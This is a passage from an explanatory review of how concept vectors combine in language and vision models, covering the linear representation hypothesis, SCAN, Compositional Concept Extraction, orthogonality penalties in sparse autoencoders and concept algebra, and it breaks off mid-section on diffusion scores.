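# How concept representations combine in language models: subspace algebra, explicit constraints and systematicity

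## What does it mean for concept representations to compose?

Concept composition in a language model is the relation between the model's internal vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for simple concepts, such as "red" and "cube", and its vector for their combination, "red cube". A language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing with such vectors. Researchers have found directions among these vectors that track single concepts, such as a sentiment, a grammatical tense or a colour. Someone who understands "red cube" and "blue sphere" will also understand "red sphere" and "blue cube". It is an open question whether a model's vectors have a structure that supports the same ability, partly because people mean several things by it. The answer also matters in practice, because a small set of concept vectors can account for a very large number of combinations only if the vectors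 combine by a known rule.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called the token's embedding. "Embedding" can also mean the single vector that some models produce for a whole sentence or picture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. At each token position, a layer uses the current vector and information from other positions to compute an update, which it adds to the current vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the values the network computes as it runs, including those in the residual stream.

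After the last layer the model has to turn a vector back into text. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector that the model has computed for the context x, γ(y) is a vector belonging to the candidate next token y, and the dot stands for the dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. The formula gives one reason why directions might matter at all. Adding a vector v to λ(x) multiplies the weight of each token y by exp(v · γ(y)), so a v that aligns with the vectors of French words, and not with those of English words, tilts the prediction towards French whatever the context was.

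### Directions, subspaces and angles

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activation or embedding space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The simplest way to get one is to average the embeddings of examples of the concept. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of pictures of red objects to get a vector for "red". They also grouped concepts into attributes, so that the concepts within each attribute are mutually exclusive. For example, the colour attribute includes red and blue, and the shape attribute includes cube and sphere.

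Take a space of only two dimensions, with

red = (1, 0), blue = (−1, 0), cube = (0, 1), sphere = (0, −1)

and suppose that a model represents each object by the sum of its colour and its shape. A red cube is then (1, 1), a blue cube (−1, 1), a red sphere (1, −1) and a blue sphere (−1, −1). Changing the colour changes only the first coordinate, and changing the shape changes only the second.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Red and cube have a cosine similarity of 0, while red and blue have one of −1. The cosine similarity between red and the red cube is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stein and colleagues use this kind of similarity to score how strongly a concept is present in an embedding.

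A concept subspace is the span (the set of all weighted sums) of the directions along which a representation changes when only that concept changes. In the example, recolouring an object from red to blue always moves it by (−2, 0), so the colour subspace is the horizontal axis. An attribute with more values may need more dimensions. Projection is the linear operation that keeps the part of a vector lying in a subspace and drops the rest. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, write it as a matrix P with P² = P, because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. The matrix I − P, where I leaves every vector unchanged, keeps exactly what P drops. For colour, P turns the red cube (1, 1) into (1, 0), and I − P turns it into (0, 1). Adding blue to (0, 1) gives the blue cube, (−1, 1).

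A concept may not have a single, unique subspace in a real model. Naowarat and colleagues used two different methods to estimate a gender subspace in BERT, a language model from 2018, and got two distinct subspaces that each preserved the gender information.

Real embeddings, unlike these four objects, are also rarely centred on the origin. If we shift all four objects by (5, 5), the red cube lies at (6, 6), the blue cube at (4, 6), the red sphere at (6, 4) and the blue sphere at (4, 4). The red objects then average (6, 5) and the cubes (5, 6). The cosine similarity between red and cube is about 0.98, and so is that between red and blue, which makes the concepts look nearly identical. Subtracting the dataset's average vector, here (5, 5), before measuring angles is called centring, and it restores (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for cube.

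### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Its best-known early evidence comes from Mikolov and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender direction separated both pairs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The name does not refer to the same claim in all of these papers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

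Exceptions have already refuted the strong reading, that every feature a network uses is a direction. Some transformers, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle. It is hard to imagine what would refute the weak reading, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. A 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows why the choice of feature matters. They fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the activations of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99 per cent.

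Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a network forms a linear representation from whether it uses one. Probes can establish the first, but even a perfect probe can't establish the second. That takes an intervention, in which researchers change the vector along the supposed direction and check that the output changes to match. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two further claims, that an activation is a sum of feature directions and that a linear function can read each feature back out. This second distinction matters under superposition, where a space stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using non-orthogonal directions.

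Much current practice assumes some version of the hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but inspect and label the directions after training. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that direction made the model write about the bridge more.

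### The principle of compositionality

Linguists and philosophers have an older account of combination, called the principle of compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the structure that joins them, determine the meaning of the whole. Structure matters because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

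Richard Montague suggested a mathematical form for the principle in 1970. For every grammatical rule F that builds an expression out of parts e₁ to eₖ, there must be an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

where m assigns each expression its meaning. One can build the sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul" and look up what it means, or one can take the meanings of "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" and apply G to them. The two routes have to arrive at the same place. A map that preserves operations in this way is a homomorphism. Nothing confines the idea to language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of road signs, whose arrows, shapes and colour patterns recur from sign to sign with much the same contribution to each. Vectors inside a network are another candidate.

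### Function, addition and behaviour

People who ask whether a model's representations compose may be asking whether the vector of a whole is a function of the vectors of its parts, whether that function is addition, or whether the model behaves correctly on combinations absent from its training data. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

For the vector of a whole to be a function of the vectors of its parts, there must be an operation * such that

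rep(a combined with b) = rep(a) * rep(b)

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, applied Montague's condition to learned vectors in this form and pointed out that it can be met trivially. If every input breaks down into parts in its own unique way, we can define rep(a) * rep(b) as whatever vector the model has for the whole. This makes * a lookup table, and any model would satisfy the equation. The claim that representations compose therefore has content only if we restrict * in advance to a limited family of operations.

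Andreas also measured compositionality by degree instead of as pass or fail. He chooses an operation, searches for the part vectors that best rebuild the model's vectors for wholes, and measures the remaining distance. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) instead starts with representations of a phrase and its two parts and searches for the function that best connects them. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, do something similar with the activations of small transformers trained from scratch. They fit linear maps, bilinear maps and small neural networks as candidates for the operation *, so a low error does not necessarily mean that the vectors add.

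Addition is a much tighter restriction. Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional when

R(a and b) = w₁R(a) + w₂R(b)

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂. The colour-and-shape example satisfies this with both weights equal to 1. A small change produces a case that does not. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, let s be 1 for cube and −1 for sphere, and place each object at (c, c × s). The red cube stays at (1, 1) and the red sphere at (1, −1), but the blue cube now lies at (−1, −1) and the blue sphere at (−1, 1). The vector of each object is still a simple function of its colour and shape. Turning a red cube blue, however, moves it by (−2, −2), and turning a red sphere blue moves it by (−2, 2). If vectors add, and each concept keeps the same weight in all its combinations, a change of colour has to be the same move for every shape.

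Compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts, depends on both the vector and what later layers do with it. Suppose that, in the additive example, a later layer learns to tell cubes from spheres using only red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes. It might learn the rule "sphere if the first coordinate minus the second is greater than 1", which is right for all three, since the differences are 0 for the red cube, 2 for the red sphere and −2 for the blue cube. But the difference for the blue sphere is also 0, so the model labels this new combination a cube even though the vectors add perfectly. In the (c, c × s) arrangement, the vectors do not add, but a layer that multiplies the two coordinates gets the shape right for all four objects, because c × c is always 1, which leaves s.

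*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses a learner's behaviour to judge whether it is compositional. It treats the inspection of internal representations as evidence on a separate question, whether a network merely implements a classical symbol system. That question is one strand of a philosophical debate about systematicity that goes back to the 1980s. Systematicity means that a system able to handle some combinations of parts can also handle recombinations of those parts.

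### How the SCAN test works

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a widely used behavioural test made of commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. "Opposite" tells the agent to turn 180 degrees before acting, so "jump opposite left" means LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "around" tells it to act after each of four quarter turns. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" reverses them. The grammar has 13 input words and 6 output actions and allows no recursion, which limits the total to 20,910 commands.

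The correct translations form a homomorphism. For any x, the translation of "x twice" is the translation of x written twice. A learner that has learned this rule from "run twice" and "walk twice", and has learned "jump" by itself, can translate "jump twice" without having seen an example of it.

The difficulty of the test depends on which commands the experimenter holds out of training. In the mildest version, Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, so the parts of a test command appear in many similar training commands. In a second version, the network trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and is tested on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48.

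The version closest to the philosophers' examples leaves all combinations containing one particular word out of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the data as templates with slots, such as "[action] [direction] and [action]". The network is trained on every filled template that does not contain "jump", plus the command "jump" by itself, and is tested on all the remaining commands, such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni made "jump" by itself about a tenth of all training presentations to make sure that the networks learned the word.

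They ran the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump". The two tests differ because the action LTURN still appears throughout the training data, since "walk left" requires it, whereas JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". They also tried adding some composed "jump" commands back into training, to see how many examples a network needs before it treats "jump" like the other verbs.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on SCAN alone, so the networks could not have seen "jump twice" anywhere else. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on a large part of the web, which is why An and Du trained their transformers from scratch.

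## Why do concepts extracted from a model often fail to combine, and which constraints help?

SCAN tests a network's outputs, but testing whether its representations combine requires concept vectors, and the result can depend on how researchers extract them. Stein and colleagues showed this in 2024 with CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They embedded the photographs with CLIP and ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The photographs closest to one direction showed white birds, and those closest to another showed small birds, but those closest to the sum of the two did not show small white birds.

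### How a concept can classify perfectly and not combine

PCA is one of several methods that extract concepts without labels. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats all these methods as dictionary learning. Each approximates a table of activations as a matrix of weights times a matrix of concept vectors, and the methods differ only in the constraints they place on the two matrices. For instance, one method requires orthogonal concept vectors, and another excludes negative numbers. Neither constraint requires the vectors for "white" and "small" to add up to the vector for "small white".

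Accurate classification doesn't guarantee it either, as Stein and colleagues illustrated with a drawing of red and blue cubes and spheres. The same point is easy to check in the earlier additive example, which has the red cube at (1, 1), the blue cube at (−1, 1), the red sphere at (1, −1) and the blue sphere at (−1, −1). Suppose that an extraction method returns

red = (1, −0.8), blue = (−1, −0.8)

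The dot product with this red vector is 0.2 for the red cube and 1.8 for the red sphere, but −1.8 for the blue cube and −0.2 for the blue sphere. Red objects score above zero and blue ones below, so the vector classifies colour perfectly, as does the blue vector. But 1.125 times the red vector plus 0.125 times the blue vector is (1, −1), which represents the red sphere, an object with no blue in it. This happens because both vectors also contain some "sphere", which doesn't stop them from classifying colour but does affect their sum.

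The same gap appeared in real embeddings. Stein and colleagues tested methods on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn objects. One method found vectors that combined poorly even though they separated samples with a concept from those without it at an average score of 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### Averages as ground truth

Researchers need a better vector for comparison before they can call an extracted one wrong. Stein and colleagues used averages of labelled examples, both for basic concepts such as "red" and for combinations such as "red sphere". Their CLEVR images each show one object in one of three colours and one of three shapes, which gives 15 averages, six for basic concepts and nine for combinations. They called these averages the ground truth, but acknowledged that an average is only a surrogate for whatever representation the model uses. One of the five methods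 that Naowarat and colleagues compared in 2026 also uses averages, spanning the concept subspace with the principal components of the class averages.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, had already given a reason to use averages. They studied CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "a blue bike" and "a red house", and called a set of embeddings decomposable if every combination satisfies

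u(colour, object) = u₀ + u(colour) + u(object)

where u₀ is the average of all the embeddings. This holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings does not depend on what they have in common, so that "blue bike" minus "red bike" equals "blue house" minus "red house". By itself the equation does not fix the colour and object vectors, because we could add any vector to all the colours and subtract it from all the objects. Trager and colleagues removed this freedom by requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero, and likewise the object vectors. They called the resulting vectors "ideal words".

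Few sets of vectors pass this test. Three colours and three shapes give nine combinations, whose vectors can span nine dimensions if they are unrelated but at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 if they are decomposable. But any set has a nearest decomposable approximation, and Trager and colleagues proved that it can be computed by averaging. The ideal word for "blue" is the average embedding of all combinations that include blue, minus the average of all embeddings.

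Even the nearest approximation can be bad. In the earlier example of vectors that do not add, the cubes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the spheres at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The cubes and the spheres both average to (0, 0), so the additive approximation keeps colour but loses shape.

Trager and colleagues also described when to expect a good fit. If CLIP's image embeddings span the whole space, its text embeddings decompose if and only if the model treats colour and object as independent given the image, meaning that for a given image, knowing the colour doesn't change the probability of each object. This condition can fail for "green house", because the two words together can also suggest a greenhouse. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the ordinary embedding of "a photo of a green house", the word "house" altered the meaning of "green". When they gave it the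 sum of the ideal words instead, "green" meant the colour, because they had averaged its ideal word over several kinds of object.

Ideal words gave encouraging but mixed results in classification. On MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with attribute-object pairs, they let CLIP compare each photograph with 360 vectors instead of 28,175 and raised its accuracy on pairs from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent. On UT-Zappos, a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent. Ideal words did better on both datasets than CLIP's embeddings of separate captions for the attribute and the object, which scored 10.0 per cent on MIT-States and 8.4 per cent on UT-Zappos.

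A third experiment used a text query and five example images to find photographs of one particular garment. Adding the average embedding of the examples to the query's embedding gave a retrieval score of 22.1. Centring that average first, by subtracting the average embedding of all garments of that type, raised the score to 37.0.

Stein and colleagues tested how well a sample's scores on two basic concepts, computed with their own averages, predict the combined concept. For red spheres, for example, they computed each sample's cosine similarity to "red" and to "sphere", then trained a linear model to predict from these two scores whether the sample was a red sphere. They measured average precision, which is 1 when all the red spheres rank above everything else. They used CLIP embeddings for CLEVR and for CUB-sub, a set of 261 bird photographs, each labelled with one of three colours and one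 of three sizes. For Truth-sub, a set of true and false statements about animals, companies and inventions, they used embeddings from Llama-2 13B Chat, a language model from 2023. The averages scored 1.000 on CLEVR, 0.808 on CUB-sub and 0.625 on Truth-sub, compared with 0.568, 0.445 and 0.461 for random vectors. Even these ground-truth averages combined least well on Truth-sub, the only dataset tested with a language model.

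### Orthogonal across attributes, free within them

After centring the embeddings, Stein and colleagues measured the angles between these averages. On all three datasets, concepts from different attributes, such as a colour and a shape, were roughly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to 0), while concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into two constraints on extraction: concepts from different attributes should be nearly orthogonal, and concepts from the same attribute need not be.

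The second constraint follows from centring. If a dataset contains equally many red, green and blue objects, the three centred averages sum to zero, so they cannot all be orthogonal to each other unless they are all zero. When the three colours are equally far apart, their vectors lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, with a cosine similarity of −0.5 between any two. With only two colours, the vectors point in opposite directions.

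PCA cannot return such a set, because it makes all its directions orthogonal. ACE, a 2019 method that clusters the embeddings and uses the cluster centres as concepts, allows any angle between two colours, but also any angle between a colour and a shape. A post on DebugML, the blog of the researchers behind the paper, says existing methods place either too many or too few constraints on orthogonality.

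### Compositional Concept Extraction

Stein and colleagues built both constraints into a method called Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE). The user supplies the embeddings as the rows of a matrix Z and chooses the number of attributes to look for, the number of concepts per attribute, and the dimension of each subspace. The method needs no labels.

1. Start with a random subspace, described by a matrix P whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors. ZP gives the coordinates of each embedding inside the subspace.
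2. Cluster the rows of ZP with spherical k-means, which groups vectors by angle. The cluster centres are the candidate concepts.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust P slightly to raise the silhouette score, which is high when samples lie close to their own cluster and far from the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subspace and the clusters settle, then save the cluster centres as the concepts of one attribute.
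5. Replace Z by Z − ZPPᵀ and return to step 1 to look for the next attribute.

The last step is called orthogonal rejection. PPᵀ projects onto the subspace, so Z − ZPPᵀ is the part of Z orthogonal to it. In the example with four objects, the first round might find the horizontal axis, where the two red objects lie at 1 and the two blue ones at −1. Rejection then moves both cubes to (0, 1) and both spheres to (0, −1), which leaves only shape for the second round. Concepts from different rounds are therefore orthogonal, but concepts from the same round can lie at whatever angles the clustering gives them.

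Maximising the silhouette score alone can produce clusters that exist only inside the chosen subspace. Step 3 therefore also rewards cluster centres that, when mapped back to the full space, point in the same direction as the average of each cluster's samples there. Removing this reward lowered the average cosine similarity between CCE's concepts and the ground truth on CLEVR from 0.99 to 0.78.

Choosing how many concepts to extract uses some knowledge of the answer. Stein and colleagues looked for three concepts per attribute on CLEVR, which has three colours and three shapes. On Truth-sub, which has two truth values and three topics, they looked for four, two and three in successive rounds. CCE recovered "red" less well when they removed some of the red objects from the data. CCE took about 191 seconds on CLEVR, compared with a tenth of a second for PCA. It also needs several images containing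 the same concept, so *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposed extracting composable concepts from a single image.

### Results with CCE

Stein and colleagues repeated the prediction test with the extracted concepts instead of the averages. In the table, DictLearn and SemiNMF are two other dictionary learning methods, and higher scores are better.

| Concepts from | CLEVR (CLIP) | CUB-sub (CLIP) | Truth-sub (Llama-2 13B Chat) |
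|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| DictLearn | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| SemiNMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE matched the ground truth on CLEVR, but PCA came close. On CUB-sub, CCE scored marginally below ACE and DictLearn. It also scored below PCA, whose failure with white and small birds had motivated CCE. On Truth-sub, CCE scored slightly below ACE. The differences from ACE on these two datasets are within the reported error. So this test gives no sign that the two constraints helped outside CLEVR's artificial images.

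CCE does better on a second measure, which follows Andreas. It rebuilds each sample's embedding as closely as possible from a non-negative weighted sum of the vectors for the concepts truly present, and records the remaining distance. CCE had the smallest average distance of all the extraction methods, with 3.163 on CLEVR (best competitor 3.367), 0.459 on CUB-sub (0.472) and 3.689 on Truth-sub (3.708). On Truth-sub it also beat the labelled averages, which scored 3.743, so those averages are not an upper limit on performance. CCE's concepts were also the closest to the labelled averages, with cosine similarities of 0.992, 0.770 and 0.804 on the three datasets, compared with 0.745, 0.719 and 0.686 for the best competitors.

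The two measures can disagree because they test different things. The first tests whether a linear model with fitted weights can identify a combination from two concept scores. The second tests whether the right vectors can rebuild the embedding when the weights can change from one sample to the next. Neither requires one fixed sum to work for every sample.

Stein and colleagues also looked for unlabeled combinations. CCE found a concept for birds held in someone's hand, and adding it to "white birds" picked out white birds in hands. The researchers named these concepts by looking at the top images, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

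Finally, they trained linear classifiers on concept scores for four larger tasks, using CLIP embeddings for the two image tasks and Llama-2 embeddings for the two text tasks. With the largest number of concepts, CCE was more accurate than the best other method on bird species (76.5 per cent against 75.8), skin lesions (80.1 against 79.7) and the truth of statements (87.9 against 87.5). On sorting newsgroup posts by topic, it reached 61.7 per cent, behind SemiNMF at 62.2 and PCA at 62.0, although the abstract reports better accuracy on all four tasks. CCE did poorly when it could use only a few concepts.

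### Does the theorem show that the constraints are necessary?

Stein and colleagues state that they prove the two properties necessary for compositionality, and according to the post on DebugML, the proof applies to a simplified setting. The theorem makes a major simplifying assumption, that the vector of each combination, such as "red cube", is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and equal spread in every direction. It defines the vector for "red" as the average of the vectors for the red combinations, then centres it. It follows that "red" and "cube" are almost orthogonal when the space has many dimensions, and that the colours cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

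The first result comes from the averaging and centring. Take l colours, m shapes and d dimensions. The average of the red combinations and the average of the cubes have exactly one vector in common, the red cube, which gives them an expected dot product of d/(lm). Each of them has the same expected dot product with the overall average, and so does the overall average with itself. After centring, the expected dot product of "red" and "cube" is therefore

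d/(lm) − d/(lm) − d/(lm) + d/(lm) = 0

The second result, as shown above, holds for centred averages of any balanced data.

To prove that representations must be orthogonal to combine, one would have to start from representations that combine and show that they are orthogonal. Stein and colleagues instead start from combinations that are independent draws, so the red cube has no more in common with the red sphere than with the blue sphere. With three colours and three shapes, nine such vectors span nine dimensions, while Trager and colleagues show that a decomposable set would span at most five. The theorem of Stein and colleagues therefore describes vectors that satisfy both constraints but do not combine. They argue that each combination is approximately the sum of its parts because it correlates with those parts and no others, but a correlation of this size leaves half of the variation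 unexplained. The best additive approximation has only four of the eight degrees of freedom, so on average it captures only half of the vectors' variation around the mean. With ten colours and ten shapes, it captures only 18/99.

Conversely, vectors can combine perfectly without being orthogonal across attributes. Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), cube is (1, 1) and sphere is (−1, −1). Adding them puts the red cube at (2, 1), the blue cube at (0, 1), the red sphere at (0, −1) and the blue sphere at (−2, −1). Averaging the two red objects gives back the exact vector for red, and the same method recovers the other three, yet red and cube have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. The definition that Trager and colleagues use allows this, so the theorem does not establish that orthogonality is necessary.

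Orthogonality does make it easier to read a concept with its own vector. In the slanted example, the dot product with red is 0 for both the blue cube and the red sphere, so it doesn't distinguish their colours. The dot product with (1, −1), which is orthogonal to cube and sphere, is 1 for both red objects and −1 for both blue ones. We can therefore still read the colour, but with a different vector from the one we add to make an object red. Stein and colleagues use the same vector to add a concept and to read it, which gives them a good practical reason to want orthogonality.

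Even then, orthogonality and accurate classification do not guarantee that adding two concept directions works. Stein and colleagues give a second proof of this guarantee, but it overlooks samples that lack only one of the two concepts. Suppose that a small white bird scores 0.2 on "white" and 0.2 on "small", a large white bird scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a small dark bird scores 0.1 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.15 classifies all three correctly on both concepts. But on the sum, the small white bird scores 0.4 and the other two score 1.0, so the only bird with both concepts scores lowest. PCA's directions are also orthogonal, so a similar problem could explain the failure that Stein and colleagues began with, though they did not check.

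### Orthogonality in sparse autoencoders

Since 2025 several groups have built orthogonality into sparse autoencoders for language models, partly because an activation can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites an argument that, without near-orthogonality, an autoencoder may fail to recover the model's true features.

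*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more specific failure, called feature composition. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few directions at a time, so if red squares are common, it can learn a single direction for "red square" instead of using "red" and "square" together. In a related failure, feature absorption, a direction for "starts with E" stays inactive on the word "elephant" because the direction for elephants also represents the word's first letter.

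A merged "red square" direction lies close to both "red" and "square", so Korznikov and colleagues added a penalty for closeness. The penalty is the square of each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other direction, averaged over all directions. To save computation, they divided the 65,536 directions into random groups of 8,192 and compared only within groups. The penalty uses the highest signed similarity, not the highest absolute value, so in practice it does not penalize opposite directions, such as two colours with a cosine similarity of −1. This allows some of the freedom within attributes that CCE provides.

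The table compares OrtSAE with BatchTopK, a standard autoencoder, and Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features in nested dictionaries, at layer 20 of two language models. The composition rate measures how well a smaller dictionary can rebuild the learned directions, so a low rate suggests that few of them are mixtures. The last column shows how well researchers can remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, by switching off directions.

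| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Composition rate (lower is better) | Absorption rate (lower is better) | Cue removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
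| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE reduced both failures compared with BatchTopK and reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. Matryoshka, which has no orthogonality penalty, did better still on absorption and cue removal. The three performed equally well on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of something like a city can be changed without affecting its other attributes. None of these measures tests whether adding the directions for "red" and "square" gives the model's representation of a red square, or whether the directions still work on combinations absent from training. Sparse autoencoders have failed on such combinations in other experiments.

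Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether orthogonality makes interventions cleaner. If an activation is a sum of unit vectors and we read each feature with a dot product, raising feature j by δ changes the reading of feature k by δ times the dot product of their vectors, so changing one feature would not affect the readings of features orthogonal to it. They penalised the squared dot products between an autoencoder's directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They then swapped the direction for one male first name with that for another while the model solved word problems, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems.

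The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2 per cent with no penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. The rest of the text also stayed slightly closer to the original with the strongest penalty, with 77.3 per cent of its tokens reappearing in order, compared with 76.3 per cent with no penalty. Weaker penalties reduced this share to 74.6 and 73.0 per cent. Swapping a name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts on which the answer depends.

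The directions in these dictionaries cannot all be orthogonal, because there are more of them than the space has dimensions. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the Welch bound implies that the squared dot product between two different vectors averages at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For three vectors in a plane, this minimum is 1/4, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart.

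*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) responds by replacing the dot product of x and y with xᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Under this inner product, directions learned from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models were approximately orthogonal, which the paper attributes to sparsity. It also makes red and cube exactly orthogonal in the slanted example above. But Miller and colleagues, using the ordinary dot product, found that directions did not become orthogonal without a penalty. Whether two concepts count as orthogonal therefore depends partly on the inner product.

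Other designs require orthogonality only between some directions, as CCE does. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an autoencoder that picks one direction at a time for each input and subtracts that direction's contribution before picking the next. This resembles CCE's orthogonal rejection, but CCE removes a whole subspace from the entire dataset at once. The autoencoder is meant to keep broad and specific concepts from interfering with each other while allowing overlap among concepts at the same level. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the vector that detects one feature and the vector that writes another, but only among the broadest features. The stated aim was to encourage compositionality, and the benefit observed in training was that fewer features went unused.

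## How can subspace algebra change one concept and leave the others alone?

Miller and colleagues changed a name in a language model's answers by exchanging one learned direction for another. Subspace algebra exchanges everything that a vector contains about one attribute, such as colour, for the corresponding part of another vector. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, worked out the theory for image generators and tested it on Stable Diffusion. In language models, researchers have used the same kind of edit mostly to find out which part of a vector affects the output.

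### The edit on colour-and-shape vectors

Concept Algebra computes

s_edit = (I − P) s[original] + P s[new]

where P projects onto the subspace of the attribute we want to change.

In the colour-and-shape example, P keeps the first coordinate. Suppose we want to turn the red cube (1, 1) blue, and our only source of blue is the blue sphere (−1, −1). The edit gives

(I − P)(1, 1) + P(−1, −1) = (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1)

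which is the blue cube. The sphere's shape plays no part, because P drops it. Plain addition of the red cube and the blue sphere would give (0, 0), which has neither colour nor shape. Adding only the vector for blue, (−1, 0), would give (0, 1), a cube with no colour, because the original red is still in the sum and cancels the blue.

The edit works without centring. If we shift all the objects by (5, 5), the red cube is at (6, 6) and the blue sphere is at (4, 4), and the edit gives (0, 6) + (4, 0) = (4, 6), the shifted blue cube. The edit preserves the shift because I − P and P sum to I. In a real model, the hard part is finding vectors that have such a subspace, and then finding P.

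### Concept distributions

Wang and colleagues use "concept" to mean an attribute with several values, such as sex or artistic style. A prompt often leaves the value open. For example, "a portrait of a mathematician" doesn't mention sex, although it almost always makes Stable Diffusion draw a man. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each prompt x as a concept distribution, a probability distribution Q_x(z, w) over the values z of one attribute and the values w of another. "A man" gives all the probability to one sex, while "a person" divides it between two. Some concept distributions match no prompt, which is useful because an edited vector may not match any prompt either.

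A representation is arithmetically composable for two attributes if

Rep(Q_Z Q_W) = Rep_Z(Q_Z) + Rep_W(Q_W)

for every concept distribution of the form Q_Z(z)Q_W(w), with each term on the right confined to a fixed subspace of its own. The product form means that the two attributes vary independently. If only the style changes, the representation moves only within the style subspace. This is additive composition again, with distributions in place of single concepts.

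### The score, and why the logarithm turns a product into a sum

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. At each step it computes how to change the current noisy image y so as to raise its probability under the prompt most quickly. This direction is the score,

s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x)

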